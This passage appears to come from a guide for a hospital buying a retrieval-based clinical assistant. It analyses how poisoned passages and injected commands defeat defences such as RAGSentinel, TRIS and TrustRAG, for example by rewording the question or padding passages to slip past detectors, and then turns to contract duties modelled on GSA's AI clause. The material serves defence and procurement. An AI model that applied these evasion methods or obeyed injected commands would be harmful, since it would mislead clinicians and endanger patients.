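Most of this came from the check for copied questions, which alone lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 4%. An attacker can defeat that check by rewording the question. Reworded passages reached the top 50 almost as often as before (4.97 out of 5), and the attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions against the first two layers. Running the third layer on every question reduced the 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer, which is longer than most nurses would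 wait for a battery time. The researchers didn't test attackers who also know which embedding model or thresholds TRIS uses.

The third layer would help the hospital least, because a model that never saw an internal rule in training has no knowledge to check a forged one against. In a small test on ten questions about events after the model's training, the layer abstained every time, so it added no protection, though it did no harm. The other layers removed all 30 poisoned passages.

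TRIS also failed when the system retrieved only five passages, with the attack succeeding 85% to 93% of the time. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few passages. Another likely reason is that five poisoned passages can fill all five places, leaving no genuine passage to keep. If TRIS rejects every passage, it sends them all to the model anyway and logs a warning. For questions about devices, a hospital should ask for a system that gives no answer when every passage is rejected.

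### Limiting the influence of any one passage

Designers can also assume that some poisoned passages will be retrieved and limit their effect. RobustRAG, which *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison, has the model read each passage separately and then combines the answers, most simply by a vote.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about a pump's battery. Seven support "four hours", two support "eight hours", and one contains no answer. An attacker who wants "eight hours" to win does the most damage by replacing passages that support "four hours" with ones that support "eight hours", because each replacement narrows the gap by two votes.

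| Passages replaced | Four hours | Eight hours | No answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 1 | Four hours |
| Two | 5 | 4 | 1 | Four hours |
| Three | 4 | 5 | 1 | Eight hours |

If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, no set of r replacements can change the winner as long as

2r < a − b

The lead here is 5 votes, so the answer is safe as long as no more than two passages are replaced. This guarantee holds however persuasive the false passages are, because each one gets only one vote. It is therefore a stronger assurance than any detector's success rate.

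But voting needs several genuine passages that each contain the answer. If only the manufacturer's manual gives the running time, one false page ties the vote and two win it. Voting also suits short answers better than explanations, which rarely match word for word. Xu and colleagues cite results in which RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer despite a limited number of malicious passages for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but for only 31% to 38% of open-ended questions.

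#### RAGSentinel

RAGSentinel keeps the idea of a majority but filters passages instead of counting votes. A separate embedding model, the encoder, reads the question alone and then with each passage. If h₀ is its internal state for the question and hᵢ its state with passage i added, the passage's effect is

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

The software keeps only the entries that respond most strongly, shrinks unusually large effects, and subtracts the average to remove what all the passages have in common. The result for each passage is zᵢ. The software then finds the geometric median c, the point with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ. On a line, this is the ordinary median, which one extreme value can't move far. For example, the values 4, 4, 5, 5 and 100 have a mean of 23.6 but a median of 5.

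Each passage then gets a score for how far it lies from the group:

dᵢ = (1 − λ)(1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + λ × (average distance to the nearest other passages)

The weight λ depends on which of the two measures varies more across the passages. RAGSentinel drops passages beyond a cut-off that it recalculates for each question, and keeps at most half of the retrieved passages, rounded up.

Quan and colleagues prove that no poisoned passages reach the final context if fewer than half the retrieved passages are poisoned, the genuine passages' embeddings are close enough together, and the poisoned passages' embeddings are far enough away. Nobody can check the last two conditions for a new attack without knowing which passages are poisoned. Some poisoned passages did get through in the tests, so real passages don't always meet those conditions.

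With the defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions when one passage in ten was poisoned, compared with 32% to 61% without it. When two were poisoned, the rate stayed below 14%. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones once four or five were poisoned, as expected from the honest-majority condition, so PoisonedRAG's usual five passages would be enough to cause this.

A filter that favors passages that agree with each other can still select irrelevant or false ones. For one question about a television series, RAGSentinel rejected both poisoned passages but ranked an irrelevant educational video about teenage love as the most trustworthy passage. The method could also reject a hospital's updated policy. If a new manual correctly gives eight hours and six older documents still give four, the new manual is the outlier. An organization therefore has to remove old versions from its index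 before it uses this kind of filter.

#### What the protection costs

Quan and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions. The table shows their results for two of the combinations of question set and language model they used, with one poisoned passage among ten.

| Defence | Attack success, Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | Correct without attack | Attack success, MS-MARCO, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct without attack | Seconds per question (Natural Questions) |
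|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 71% | 32% | 86% | 0.49 |
| RAGSentinel | 4% | 69% | 5% | 72% | 0.99 |
| RobustRAG | 11% | 64% | 6% | 79% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG | 18% | 76% | 8% | 89% | 2.80 |

TrustRAG clusters similar passages and consults the model's own knowledge. Using that knowledge may be why it improved accuracy on these public questions, but it would help less with questions about private policies.

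The loss of correct answers can easily outweigh the protection. If the MS-MARCO figures applied to a hospital with 10,000 questions a month, 10 of them under attack, RAGSentinel would prevent about 3 successful attacks and lose about 1,400 correct answers. That could be reasonable if the lost answers became refusals rather than wrong answers and the attacks concerned drug doses, but it would make little sense for questions about parking. The integrator can switch on such a filter only for high-risk questions, or only when a retrieved passage comes from outside the hospital.

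#### When the attacker knows the defence

Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks on RAGSentinel. Each generated 50 poisoned passages and chose the one most likely to get past a particular step of the defence. They succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, only slightly more often than the ordinary attack. The attacker chose passages using the same encoder as the defence, which made the test harder for the defence. But choosing from 50 ready-made passages is a mild form of adaptation, and an attacker who could query the defender's encoder and rewrite the text repeatedly might do better.

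Surveys disagree about how often researchers test defences against attackers who know about them (adaptive testing). Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested this way. Liu and colleagues, who searched later and used different criteria, had little concern about how 51% of the studies on poisoning, injection and attribution handled adaptive testing. But only 11 of all 118 studies let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the replies. Most researchers also tested their own defence, and 92% of the studies reported that it improved protection.

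### Why a good ranking can produce bad decisions

A detector usually gives each chunk a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks a chunk. Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned chunk scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A filter can score every poisoned chunk above every genuine one and still block none of them if its threshold is too high. For example, if three poisoned chunks score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 and every genuine chunk scores below 0.20, AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 lets all three through.

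Kumar and Sahaym found nearly this failure in a detector they had trained themselves. On medical questions, it caught every poisoned passage in the original test. They then padded the poisoned passages with meaningless shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones. AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its chosen threshold. With a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed 32%. The detector still generally ranked poisoned passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but its threshold suited the unpadded poison.

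Shortcuts in the test material made the detector look better than it was. The poisoned medical passages had a median length of 42 words, much shorter than the genuine ones, and word count alone separated the two perfectly. A second shortcut is that PoisonedRAG copies the question into every poisoned passage, so a detector can look for the question without assessing the rest.

| Detector | Change to the poisoned passages | AUROC | Poison missed |
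|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Copied question removed (Natural Questions) | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19% → 76% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Padded with shuffled words (medical) | Gives no score | 0% → 83% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own | Padded with shuffled words (medical) | 1.000 → 0.953 | 0% → 99% |

Removing the question hindered the attacker only slightly, as the retriever still found 93% of the passages. However, the collection was small, and the retriever would probably miss more of them in a larger one.

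A third shortcut is to treat repetition as a sign of poisoning. TrustRAG's first stage removes passages that closely resemble each other, such as the five that the PoisonedRAG attack supplies. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's own code on the original attack, it removed 99% of the poisoned passages but left no passages at all for 84 of 100 questions, because the top five results were all poisoned. In such a case, the nurse would avoid the false answer but have no retrieved evidence for the correct one.

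The study surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In 8 of them, including the one for TRIS, the poisoned passages contained the target question. In 5 others, the passages had a length or repetition cue instead. Twelve evaluations, again including the one for TRIS, reported no false-alarm rate (the share of genuine chunks that a detector flags) at the threshold they used. The TRIS evaluation did test reworded questions, however.

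Kumar and Sahaym used only 40 test questions per collection and had to rebuild several of the defences themselves, so their exact percentages may not carry over to a supplier's product. They also make no claims for their own detector, and an attacker who could try up to 500 variations got 97.7% of poisoned passages past it. Buyers should ask a supplier for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the product will use, from tests with poisoned text that doesn't copy the question or stand out by its length.

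### A million chunks and a hundred poisoned ones

As with TRACE, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned chunks are rare. In a store of 1,000,000 chunks, 100 of them poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag 95 poisoned chunks and 9,999 genuine ones.

| | Chunks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
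| Genuine | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 336 hours. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add five real alarms without reducing the number of false ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. At 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real, but a threshold that strict would probably miss more of the poisoned text.

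A better option is to scan fewer chunks. Suppose 20,000 chunks come from public web pages and the hospital has good reason to think that any poisoned chunks are among them. If it scans only those, the same detector raises 199 false alarms and 95 real ones, so about a third of the alarms the employee checks are real. Source rules and detection therefore work better together, because the hospital can use the rules to choose which chunks to scan.

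When the detector runs on each question instead, its false alarms remove genuine evidence. With ten genuine chunks per question and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 5%, it is about 40%. The other nine chunks will often contain the answer anyway, but the loss is serious if the missing chunk holds an exception, such as one for newborns.

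The delay that filters add varies just as widely. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured an average of 19 milliseconds per question for a clustering filter called RAGDefender and 125 milliseconds for TrustRAG's first stage. A method that checks passages for contradictions took 7.3 seconds and also flagged 42% of genuine passages.

### Treating retrieved text as data

Some defences against injected commands don't depend on recognising the attack. The integrator can place each retrieved chunk between boundary markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to report on, never as instructions. Using a new random marker for each question prevents an attacker from writing a fake end marker into a document. The software can also repeat this instruction after the last chunk.

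Xu and colleagues describe BIPIA, a benchmark of injected commands that evaluates boundary marking and explicit reminders. Neither guarantees that the model will ignore those commands, but marking adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to omit it. Marking a false page about pump batteries as data has no effect, since that page may still be the model's only source for the running time.

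Restricting what the system can do after it reads untrusted text is more dependable than filtering the text. Once a chunk from an outside email or web page enters the context, the assistant can still answer, but for the rest of the conversation the software blocks it from sending messages, opening web addresses, loading outside images or writing to its memory unless the user confirms. Ordinary program code has to enforce this restriction, because if the model decides whether it applies, an injected command might cause the model to lift it.

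The restriction also has to cover text the assistant derives from outside sources. If the assistant summarises an outside email and saves the summary, the software must treat the summary as outside text when a later conversation retrieves it. Otherwise, an attacker can bypass the restriction by getting instructions into the summary.

CaMeL, a design that Kumar and Sahaym class as capability-based isolation, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the steps to carry it out, so a command hidden in a document can't add a step. The other reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and returns only pieces of information such as a name or a date. Software tracks where each piece came from and checks it against the rules before any tool uses it.

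A planted document can still corrupt a piece of information. In the earlier example of the false shift list, the plan would be what the nurse wanted, but the patient's results would still go to the outsider. The hospital also needs a rule that the system may send patient data only to addresses taken from the staff directory.

These limits make the assistant less convenient. An assistant that can't act on outside text can't book a delivery slot that a supplier offers by email, and staff who see too many confirmation requests will soon approve them without reading them. The hospital should reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, and show the nurse the exact recipient and the full text before the assistant sends anything outside the hospital.

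## Putting the controls into a contract

Unless the contract prevents it, an integrator can set up good filters before the sale and loosen them afterwards, for example to speed up answers. A tender might say only that "the supplier shall secure the knowledge base". "Knowledge base" could mean just the original files, or also every chunk, embedding and cached answer made from them. The clause has no test for "secure", no deadline and no consequence for failure. If a false page about pump batteries misleads a nurse, the integrator can point to the server's password and the encrypted disks, which may well satisfy the clause.

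### From a promise to a duty

To be enforceable, a duty has to name who must act, what they must do, what evidence they supply, by when, and what follows if they fail. For the hospital, one part of the sentence could become:

> The integrator shall keep in the live index only chunks that have a complete lineage record. By the fifth working day of each month, it shall send the hospital a machine-readable list of all chunks in the index, with the fields in Schedule 2. It shall hide any chunk without a complete record within four hours of finding it or receiving the hospital's report of it, whichever is earlier. If the list is late, or omits a chunk that the hospital finds in the index, that month's fee falls by 5%. After three such failures in twelve months, the hospital may end the contract without charge.

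Schedule 2 would list the lineage fields, including the approver and the derived copies. The contract needs separate duties for the other controls. The figures below are starting points for negotiation.

| The integrator must | Evidence | Deadline | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index only sources on the hospital's approved list | Name of the hospital's approver for each source | Before indexing | It removes the source and everything made from it, at its own cost |
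| Hide a document when the hospital asks | Time stamps and a repeat of the question that exposed the problem | 4 hours, day or night | The monthly fee falls by 1% for each further hour, up to 10% |
| Check permissions before each search | Log of decisions | Every question | The higher liability cap for data breaches applies |
| Log the chunks supplied for each answer | Export of the log | Kept for 12 months, delivered within one working day | In a dispute, it must prove that its system did not cause the error |
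| Report suspected poisoning or injected commands | List of affected sources and answers | 24 hours after the first suspicion | It pays for the hospital's investigation |
| Return and then delete the hospital's data at the end | Deletion record for each type of copy | 30 days, or 90 for backups | The hospital withholds the final payment |

The contract includes a consequence for a missing log because a supplier could otherwise benefit from poor or lost records if the hospital carried the whole burden of proof.

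The contract should require a result when the supplier controls the outcome, and only reasonable efforts when the outcome depends on someone else. The integrator controls whether its software logs chunks or hides a document, so it can promise a result. It can't control when a model developer retires a model, so reasonable efforts are fair there. If a supplier wants "reasonable efforts" for every duty, the hospital should ask which outside party could stop the supplier from performing each one.

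### Retrieval duties in the US government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other federal agencies buy from, wrote duties like these into its clause 552.239-7001 during 2026. It published a first draft in March and a second on 17 June. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), the official notice of the second draft, invited comments until 3 August. GSA published the final text at the end of September. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", so it applies as agency policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

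The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named retrieval-augmented generation. It required suppliers to disclose the retrieval method and give "complete source attribution", with direct links and the relevant excerpts. It also required them to provide tools for exporting custom knowledge bases, delete government data and its derivatives at the end of the contract, and let the government test the live system with its own benchmarks.

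The final text kept at least three of these four duties, with changes. The last column of the table follows *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary for private buyers.

| Duty | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose retrieval | Method, all sources, links and excerpts | Disclosure of intermediate steps | Summary that includes retrieval sources, as far as the system records them |
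| Export | All government data, including custom knowledge bases | A data portability requirement | Not mentioned by Zava |
| Delete | Data, copies, backups and derivatives, with written certification | Permanent deletion, with certification | Also names embeddings, indexes and caches; written documentation |
| Allow the buyer's own tests | Supplier must provide the tools | Government evaluation against its own standards | Supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |

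The final wording weakened the disclosure duty. The supplier now owes a summary of retrieval sources only "to the extent the system performs and records those functions", in Zava's paraphrase, so a supplier whose system records little has little to disclose. If a required capability is missing when the government awards the contract, the supplier may offer an interim solution while it makes best efforts to build the capability. Zava mentions neither links nor excerpts. For the hospital, excerpts matter most with web pages, which can change without notice. A hospital that borrows the final wording should therefore add a duty to record the chunks, because the supplier may otherwise have no records to disclose.

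A listed source, like a citation, may have had little influence on the answer, a problem that Wallat (2025) investigates. GSA acknowledges a similar limit in its final clause, which describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The hospital should ask for the chunks that entered the context, which ordinary software can record exactly. A supplier probably can't keep a promise to disclose the reason for each answer.

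The final clause may not include the export duty. The software industry asked GSA to revise the portability requirement in the June draft, so that draft still contained one. Zava's article on the final clause covers disclosure, testing and deletion but doesn't mention an export duty, though a short commentary may have left it out. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that the federal wording includes it. The March version is a good model either way, because it required an export complete enough to rebuild the data and its relationships in another system. For the hospital, the export should include the original files, the chunks, the lineage records and the permission labels. The embeddings are less useful, since a new integrator with a different embedding model would have to recalculate them.

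The final text makes the deletion requirement more precise by covering "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", so a supplier can't reasonably claim that deleting the uploaded files is enough. The supplier also has to document the deletion in writing, where the March draft required it to "certify" deletion. This change may reflect a general rule in GSA's revised purchasing regulations. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that GSA may not demand certifications from contractors unless a particular statute allows it. The hospital loses nothing by following the newer wording, because a certificate may be one signed sentence, while a deletion record can list the index, each cache and each backup with a date. Zava recommends asking for the format of this record before signing.

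The most useful feature of the right to test is that it covers the system as deployed and configured for its users. A test of the language model alone would miss the retriever, the store and the filters.

### Which suppliers the clause reaches

A flow-down is a contract duty that the main supplier must pass on to its subcontractors. The hospital needs one because it normally has no contract with the cloud company that hosts its chunks and can't enforce the integrator's promises against that company.

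Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements in GSA's June draft reached developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including firms that weren't party to the main contract. The final version defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main supplier must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. The supplier must also use best efforts to vet them and show compliance through the flow-down terms, statements from the subcontractors and records of its checks.

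For the hospital, such a rule would cover a firm that runs the document store and probably an outside embedding service. It would not cover the pump manufacturer or a web page's publisher, because neither handles the hospital's data.

That is a serious gap for a buyer worried about poisoning. GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data from leaks and misuse, so its duties cover the buyer's data as it passes out through the supply chain. Poisoned text comes into the system from outsiders who may never see that data. A hospital that copied the clause would have reasonable terms on confidentiality and deletion but would still need its own terms on approved sources, checks before indexing and the removal of false documents.

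The March draft also required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider. This duty is worth borrowing because it would let the hospital object before its whole collection passed through a new embedding service.

### What industry objected to

Software companies and contractors pressed GSA for changes in both rounds of comments. Kramarczyk and Robbins, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, list the main complaints about the March draft as its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. Much of the argument since has been about political neutrality and open-source models. A few objections bear directly on retrieval. They came mainly from two trade associations, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in *Comments on Proposed GSA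 Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), and the Business Software Alliance, in a 2026 submission.

| Objection to the June draft | Raised by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers can't impose duties on model developers | Both | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| The clause covers search software and knowledge bases that aren't themselves generative AI | Business Software Alliance | Retrieval sources, embeddings and indexes still fall under some duties |
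| The government would own answers derived from a supplier's knowledge base | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Outputs exclude the supplier's underlying data |
| The clause overrides all commercial terms | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | The override remains |

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and exclude the search infrastructure that feeds a model. It argued that most of the requirements concerned measures that only the original developer controls. That argument is fair for model training but much weaker for retrieval, because the integrator chooses the sources, runs the search and can log the chunks without the developer's help. If GSA had accepted the exclusion in full, the clause would not have covered the part of the system where document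 poisoning takes place.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked for a safe harbour that would protect a supplier from liability if a model provider refused to change its terms or disclose information. A small integrator has little power over a large AI company, but with a general safe harbour, the hospital would bear the consequences of every refusal without taking part in the negotiation. A better arrangement is for the integrator to list, before signing, each duty that an upstream supplier has refused. The hospital can then accept the gap, ask for a lower price or choose another supplier.

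Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, calls the final text a stronger foundation for protecting government data (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements but still expects parts of the text to keep technology companies out of the public-sector market.

### The 72-hour notice

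The final clause requires a supplier to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. In the March draft, the 72 hours ran from the discovery of a confirmed or suspected security incident.

If an outsider takes over the pump manufacturer's account and uploads a false manual, the integrator may have followed every term of the contract and so have no violation to report. The contract should therefore require the integrator to notify the hospital of events such as a suspected false document or injected command, whoever is to blame.

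Three days is also too long for a clinical assistant. If staff ask about pump batteries ten times a day, a supplier that uses the full 72 hours allows about 30 more answers based on the false manual. The hospital needs the document hidden within hours, though a full report can follow.

GSA also requires a supplier to report a change that materially degrades truthfulness or weakens safeguards within seven calendar days of identifying it. Zava observes that this gives buyers no advance warning. The deadline also favours suppliers that never test their changes, since they may never identify a problem. The hospital can require advance notice of any change to the model, the embedding model, the reranker or a filter's threshold, because the supplier always knows when it makes one.

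The March draft required suppliers to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. That doesn't help if the logs were deleted before anyone discovered the incident. If a supplier normally deletes logs after 30 days and a false manual stays in the store for six months before anyone finds it, the logs for the first five months of affected answers will be gone. Routine retention has to cover the time a poisoned document might go unnoticed, which is why the hospital's table specifies 12 months. Longer retention also means storing more sensitive data, because the logs will contain staff questions about patients and need the same protection as other patient data.

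### Precedence over the supplier's terms

Software often comes with its own terms of service. If a nurse clicks "I agree" at the first login, the supplier may later argue that the hospital accepted a lower liability limit or gave permission to use its data. GSA's final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking or merely by browsing. The hospital can easily copy this and should add that individual employees can't change the contract.

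The rule applies only between the parties to the contract. A cloud company can still hold the integrator to its standard terms, in which case the integrator owes the hospital more than the cloud company owes the integrator. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to this position. From the buyer's side, though, the integrator is better placed to close the gap because it chose the cloud company.

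Standard terms can conflict with a buyer's needs. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned contractors that most commercial AI platforms' terms do not prohibit training on customer data, and that many claim the right to do it. The *Service Terms of Use* of Thinking Machines, an AI laboratory, let the company add or remove access to models at any time at its sole discretion. They also disclaim responsibility for the creation of models that customers fine-tune through the service, and offer no warranties for models supplied for evaluation.

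Those terms cover models, not document stores, and one laboratory's terms can't represent the whole market, but they show what to look for. An integrator that builds on a service whose models can be withdrawn without notice can't honestly promise the hospital a stable system unless it has a replacement ready. A hospital should ask for the upstream terms that apply to its store, embeddings and model, and compare them with the integrator's promises.

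### Libraries that belong to the supplier

An integrator may supply its own documents, such as a ready-made library of clinical summaries. GSA calls this material "Background Data". The June draft covered knowledge bases that existed before the contract, including text the system reaches through embeddings or vector stores. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that this left unclear the status of material developed later. It also argued that the government would own every answer drawn from a supplier's library, and with it some of the supplier's intellectual property.

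GSA accepted much of this. Background Data now includes knowledge bases developed independently of the contract, whenever they were built. The government owns the system's outputs but not those knowledge bases, and the definition of outputs excludes the supplier's underlying data and other firms' proprietary data.

A supplier that sells the same library to fifty hospitals can reasonably keep ownership of it when one of them leaves, but this creates a problem for investigations. Suppose a nurse received a dangerous answer in May, the contract ended in June, and the hospital starts an inquiry in September. The hospital has the answer, but the passage behind it belongs to the former supplier, which may have revised it since. The contract should let the hospital keep the excerpts used in its answers for as long as it keeps the answers, but only for investigations.

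A supplier that owns the library should also be responsible for false or outdated entries, subject to the liability cap, because the hospital can't inspect how the supplier wrote and checked them. The supplier should have to withdraw a faulty entry for all its customers and tell them which of their answers used it.

### Who does what in the hospital

The duties depend on who controls each kind of document.

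| Subject | Hospital | Integrator | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital policies | Approves the wording, sets expiry dates, reports withdrawals | Stops retrieving a withdrawn version within 4 hours | None |
| Pump manuals | Approves changes to device limits | Holds new revisions until approval | Manufacturer announces each revision and confirms it on request |
| Public web pages | Approves each site and the subjects it may cover | Applies those limits and saves a copy of each page used | Publishers owe nothing |
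| Integrator's clinical library | Decides which questions may use it | Checks, updates and corrects the content | Licensed publishers answer to the integrator |
| Document store and embeddings | Approves a change of provider | Is liable for the store operator's failures as for its own | Store operator accepts the flow-down terms |
| Access rights | Keeps staff groups up to date | Applies them before each search | None |
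| Language model | Approves a new version | Passes on retirement notices and arranges time to test the successor | Developer follows its standard terms |

The manufacturer's duties belong in the separate contract for the pumps, where the hospital can require notice of new manuals and a named contact who can confirm a changed figure. A purchasing department that treats the assistant as an IT project may miss this, because another team buys the pumps.

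GSA's clause offers a realistic standard for model retirement. A supplier must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to a successor while the old model still runs, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the supplier must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The hospital needs this time even if nothing in the store changes, because a new model may treat the same chunks differently.

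#### When the buyer's own document is wrong

An integrator will reasonably refuse to guarantee documents that the hospital wrote. If the policy office types "eight hours" instead of "four", the error is the hospital's. But the integrator can still be at fault for what its system does with the text, and a contract that excludes all liability for "customer content" would excuse those failures too.

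Time stamps can separate the losses the hospital should bear from those the integrator should bear. For example, the policy office might withdraw a transfer policy and notify the integrator at 9 a.m. on a Monday, with four hours allowed for removal. If a nurse receives the old rule at 11 a.m., the hospital bears the loss because it agreed to the delay. If the nurse receives it at 3 p.m., the integrator bears the loss because it missed the deadline. If the policy office forgot to send the notice, the hospital bears the loss regardless of the time. The exclusion could therefore cover the accuracy of the hospital's documents while leaving the integrator liable for retrieving withdrawn versions, splitting a rule from its exception, or showing text to people who shouldn't see it.

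Splitting a rule from its exception is the hardest of these to judge, because no chunking method is perfect. The hospital could mark passages that must stay together, such as a dose and its warnings, and require the integrator not to split them.

This division settles only who reimburses whom. An injured patient will probably turn to the hospital first, regardless of its contract with a software firm.

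### Warranties and liability caps

A warranty is a promise that something is true, with a remedy if it isn't. An integrator can warrant facts about its own work, such as that every account able to write to the store is on a list, that permission checks run before the search, and that the filters match the versions and thresholds named in the contract. It can't honestly warrant that the store contains no false documents, because a good forgery can pass every check. If an integrator offers that warranty, the hospital should check the rest of the contract for an exclusion that cancels it.

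Suppliers also cap what they will pay. In GSA's March draft, a supplier owed reasonable decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract for breach of the political-neutrality principles. That clause didn't make the supplier owe them for failing to disclose sources or delete embeddings. The June draft added a cap. It also required the government to give written notice and time to fix the problem before termination, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. According to Will, the final cap is 25% of the affected order. For a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000 towards decommissioning.

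For the hospital, a liability cap's exclusions may matter as much as its size. Suppose the integrator charges $200,000 a year and offers a cap of one year's fee. After a poisoning incident, staff recheck 3,000 answers at five minutes each, which takes 250 hours and costs $15,000 at $60 an hour. This is far below the cap, but the integrator may refuse to pay if the contract excludes "indirect losses" without defining them. The contract should list outside investigators, index rebuilding, and staff time for tracing and rechecking as recoverable costs.

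A serious injury or a large leak of patient records could cost many times $200,000. The hospital can ask for a separate, higher cap for these events. It should also check that the integrator has insurance to match, because a firm with ten employees and no insurance might be unable to pay a $5 million claim even if the cap allows it.

Smaller payments are meant to change the supplier's behaviour before anything goes wrong. Let c be what the supplier saves by neglecting a duty, L what it loses if the hospital finds out, and p the probability that the hospital does. Leaving reputation aside, the supplier has a financial reason to perform only if

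p × L > c

Suppose keeping 12 months of logs costs the integrator $20,000 a year. The 5% fee reduction in the model clause is worth only about $833 a month, so the integrator would save money by not keeping the logs even if the reduction applied every month. Losing the contract might cost it $60,000 in profit, in which case the threat of termination would deter it only if the hospital had a better than one-in-three chance of detecting the failure. Fee reductions are therefore useful mainly as steps towards termination, and the right to check compliance matters as much as the size of the penalty.

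A hospital that depends on the assistant can't leave overnight when it terminates, so the contract should require the old integrator to keep the service running, at the normal price, until the export works in the new system. The hospital also needs a milder remedy than termination. GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance issues. A hospital should be able to suspend one source or one function, such as sending email, and stop paying for whatever it suspends.

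### Audit and testing rights

An audit right often covers only the supplier's documents. To audit a retrieval system, the hospital needs access to the live index, the list of accounts that can write to it, and the logs. It also needs written permission to add harmless test documents to the store, because standard terms may prohibit anything that resembles an attack.

Buyers and suppliers disagree about whether the supplier may see the tests in advance. GSA's March draft treated benchmarks and methods as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. The Business Software Alliance wanted widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Its concern is legitimate, because a supplier can't fix a failure it isn't allowed to see. But a supplier that knows the questions can tune the system to pass them. The hospital can keep its questions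 secret until the test is over, then give the supplier the ones the system failed and replace them before the next round.

A cloud company with thousands of customers won't let each one inspect its data centres. An independent auditor's report is a reasonable substitute for inspecting the buildings and the shared software. But it can't show whether the hospital's withdrawn policies are still in its index, so the contract should keep the hospital's right to inspect that index.

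### Buyers without GSA's weight

The federal government could impose terms that a hospital can't. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described the March terms as take-it-or-leave-it, giving suppliers on a major federal purchasing schedule 60 days to accept them or lose access to the schedule. The law firm also warned that non-compliance could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, with triple damages and a penalty for each invoice. A hospital that borrows GSA's wording doesn't get that enforcement, so it has to write its own consequences into the contract.

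Even GSA had to accept a liability cap, a narrower flow-down and several duties reduced to "best efforts". A single hospital should expect to win less. Zava suggests borrowing the clause's structure without assuming GSA's bargaining power, and concentrating on rights the buyer can test.

For retrieval, I would rank the requests by how little they cost the supplier and how much the hospital could do with them.

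The first term to negotiate is a log of retrieved chunks, followed by the ability to hide a document immediately and the right to leave with a usable copy of the data. The integrator controls all three, so it can't use a model developer as an excuse to refuse them. A higher liability cap is also worth asking for, but a large supplier is less likely to agree to it.

Adding a control after the contract is signed usually costs the buyer more. Under GSA's rules, a contracting officer may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return. If a hospital asks for logs a year after signing, its supplier will usually want something in return too. Before the award, while several suppliers are still competing, the hospital can make providing logs a condition of the tender. It can also use the pilot to check that the supplier provides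 the evidence, by retrieving one log, hiding one document and exporting one folder.

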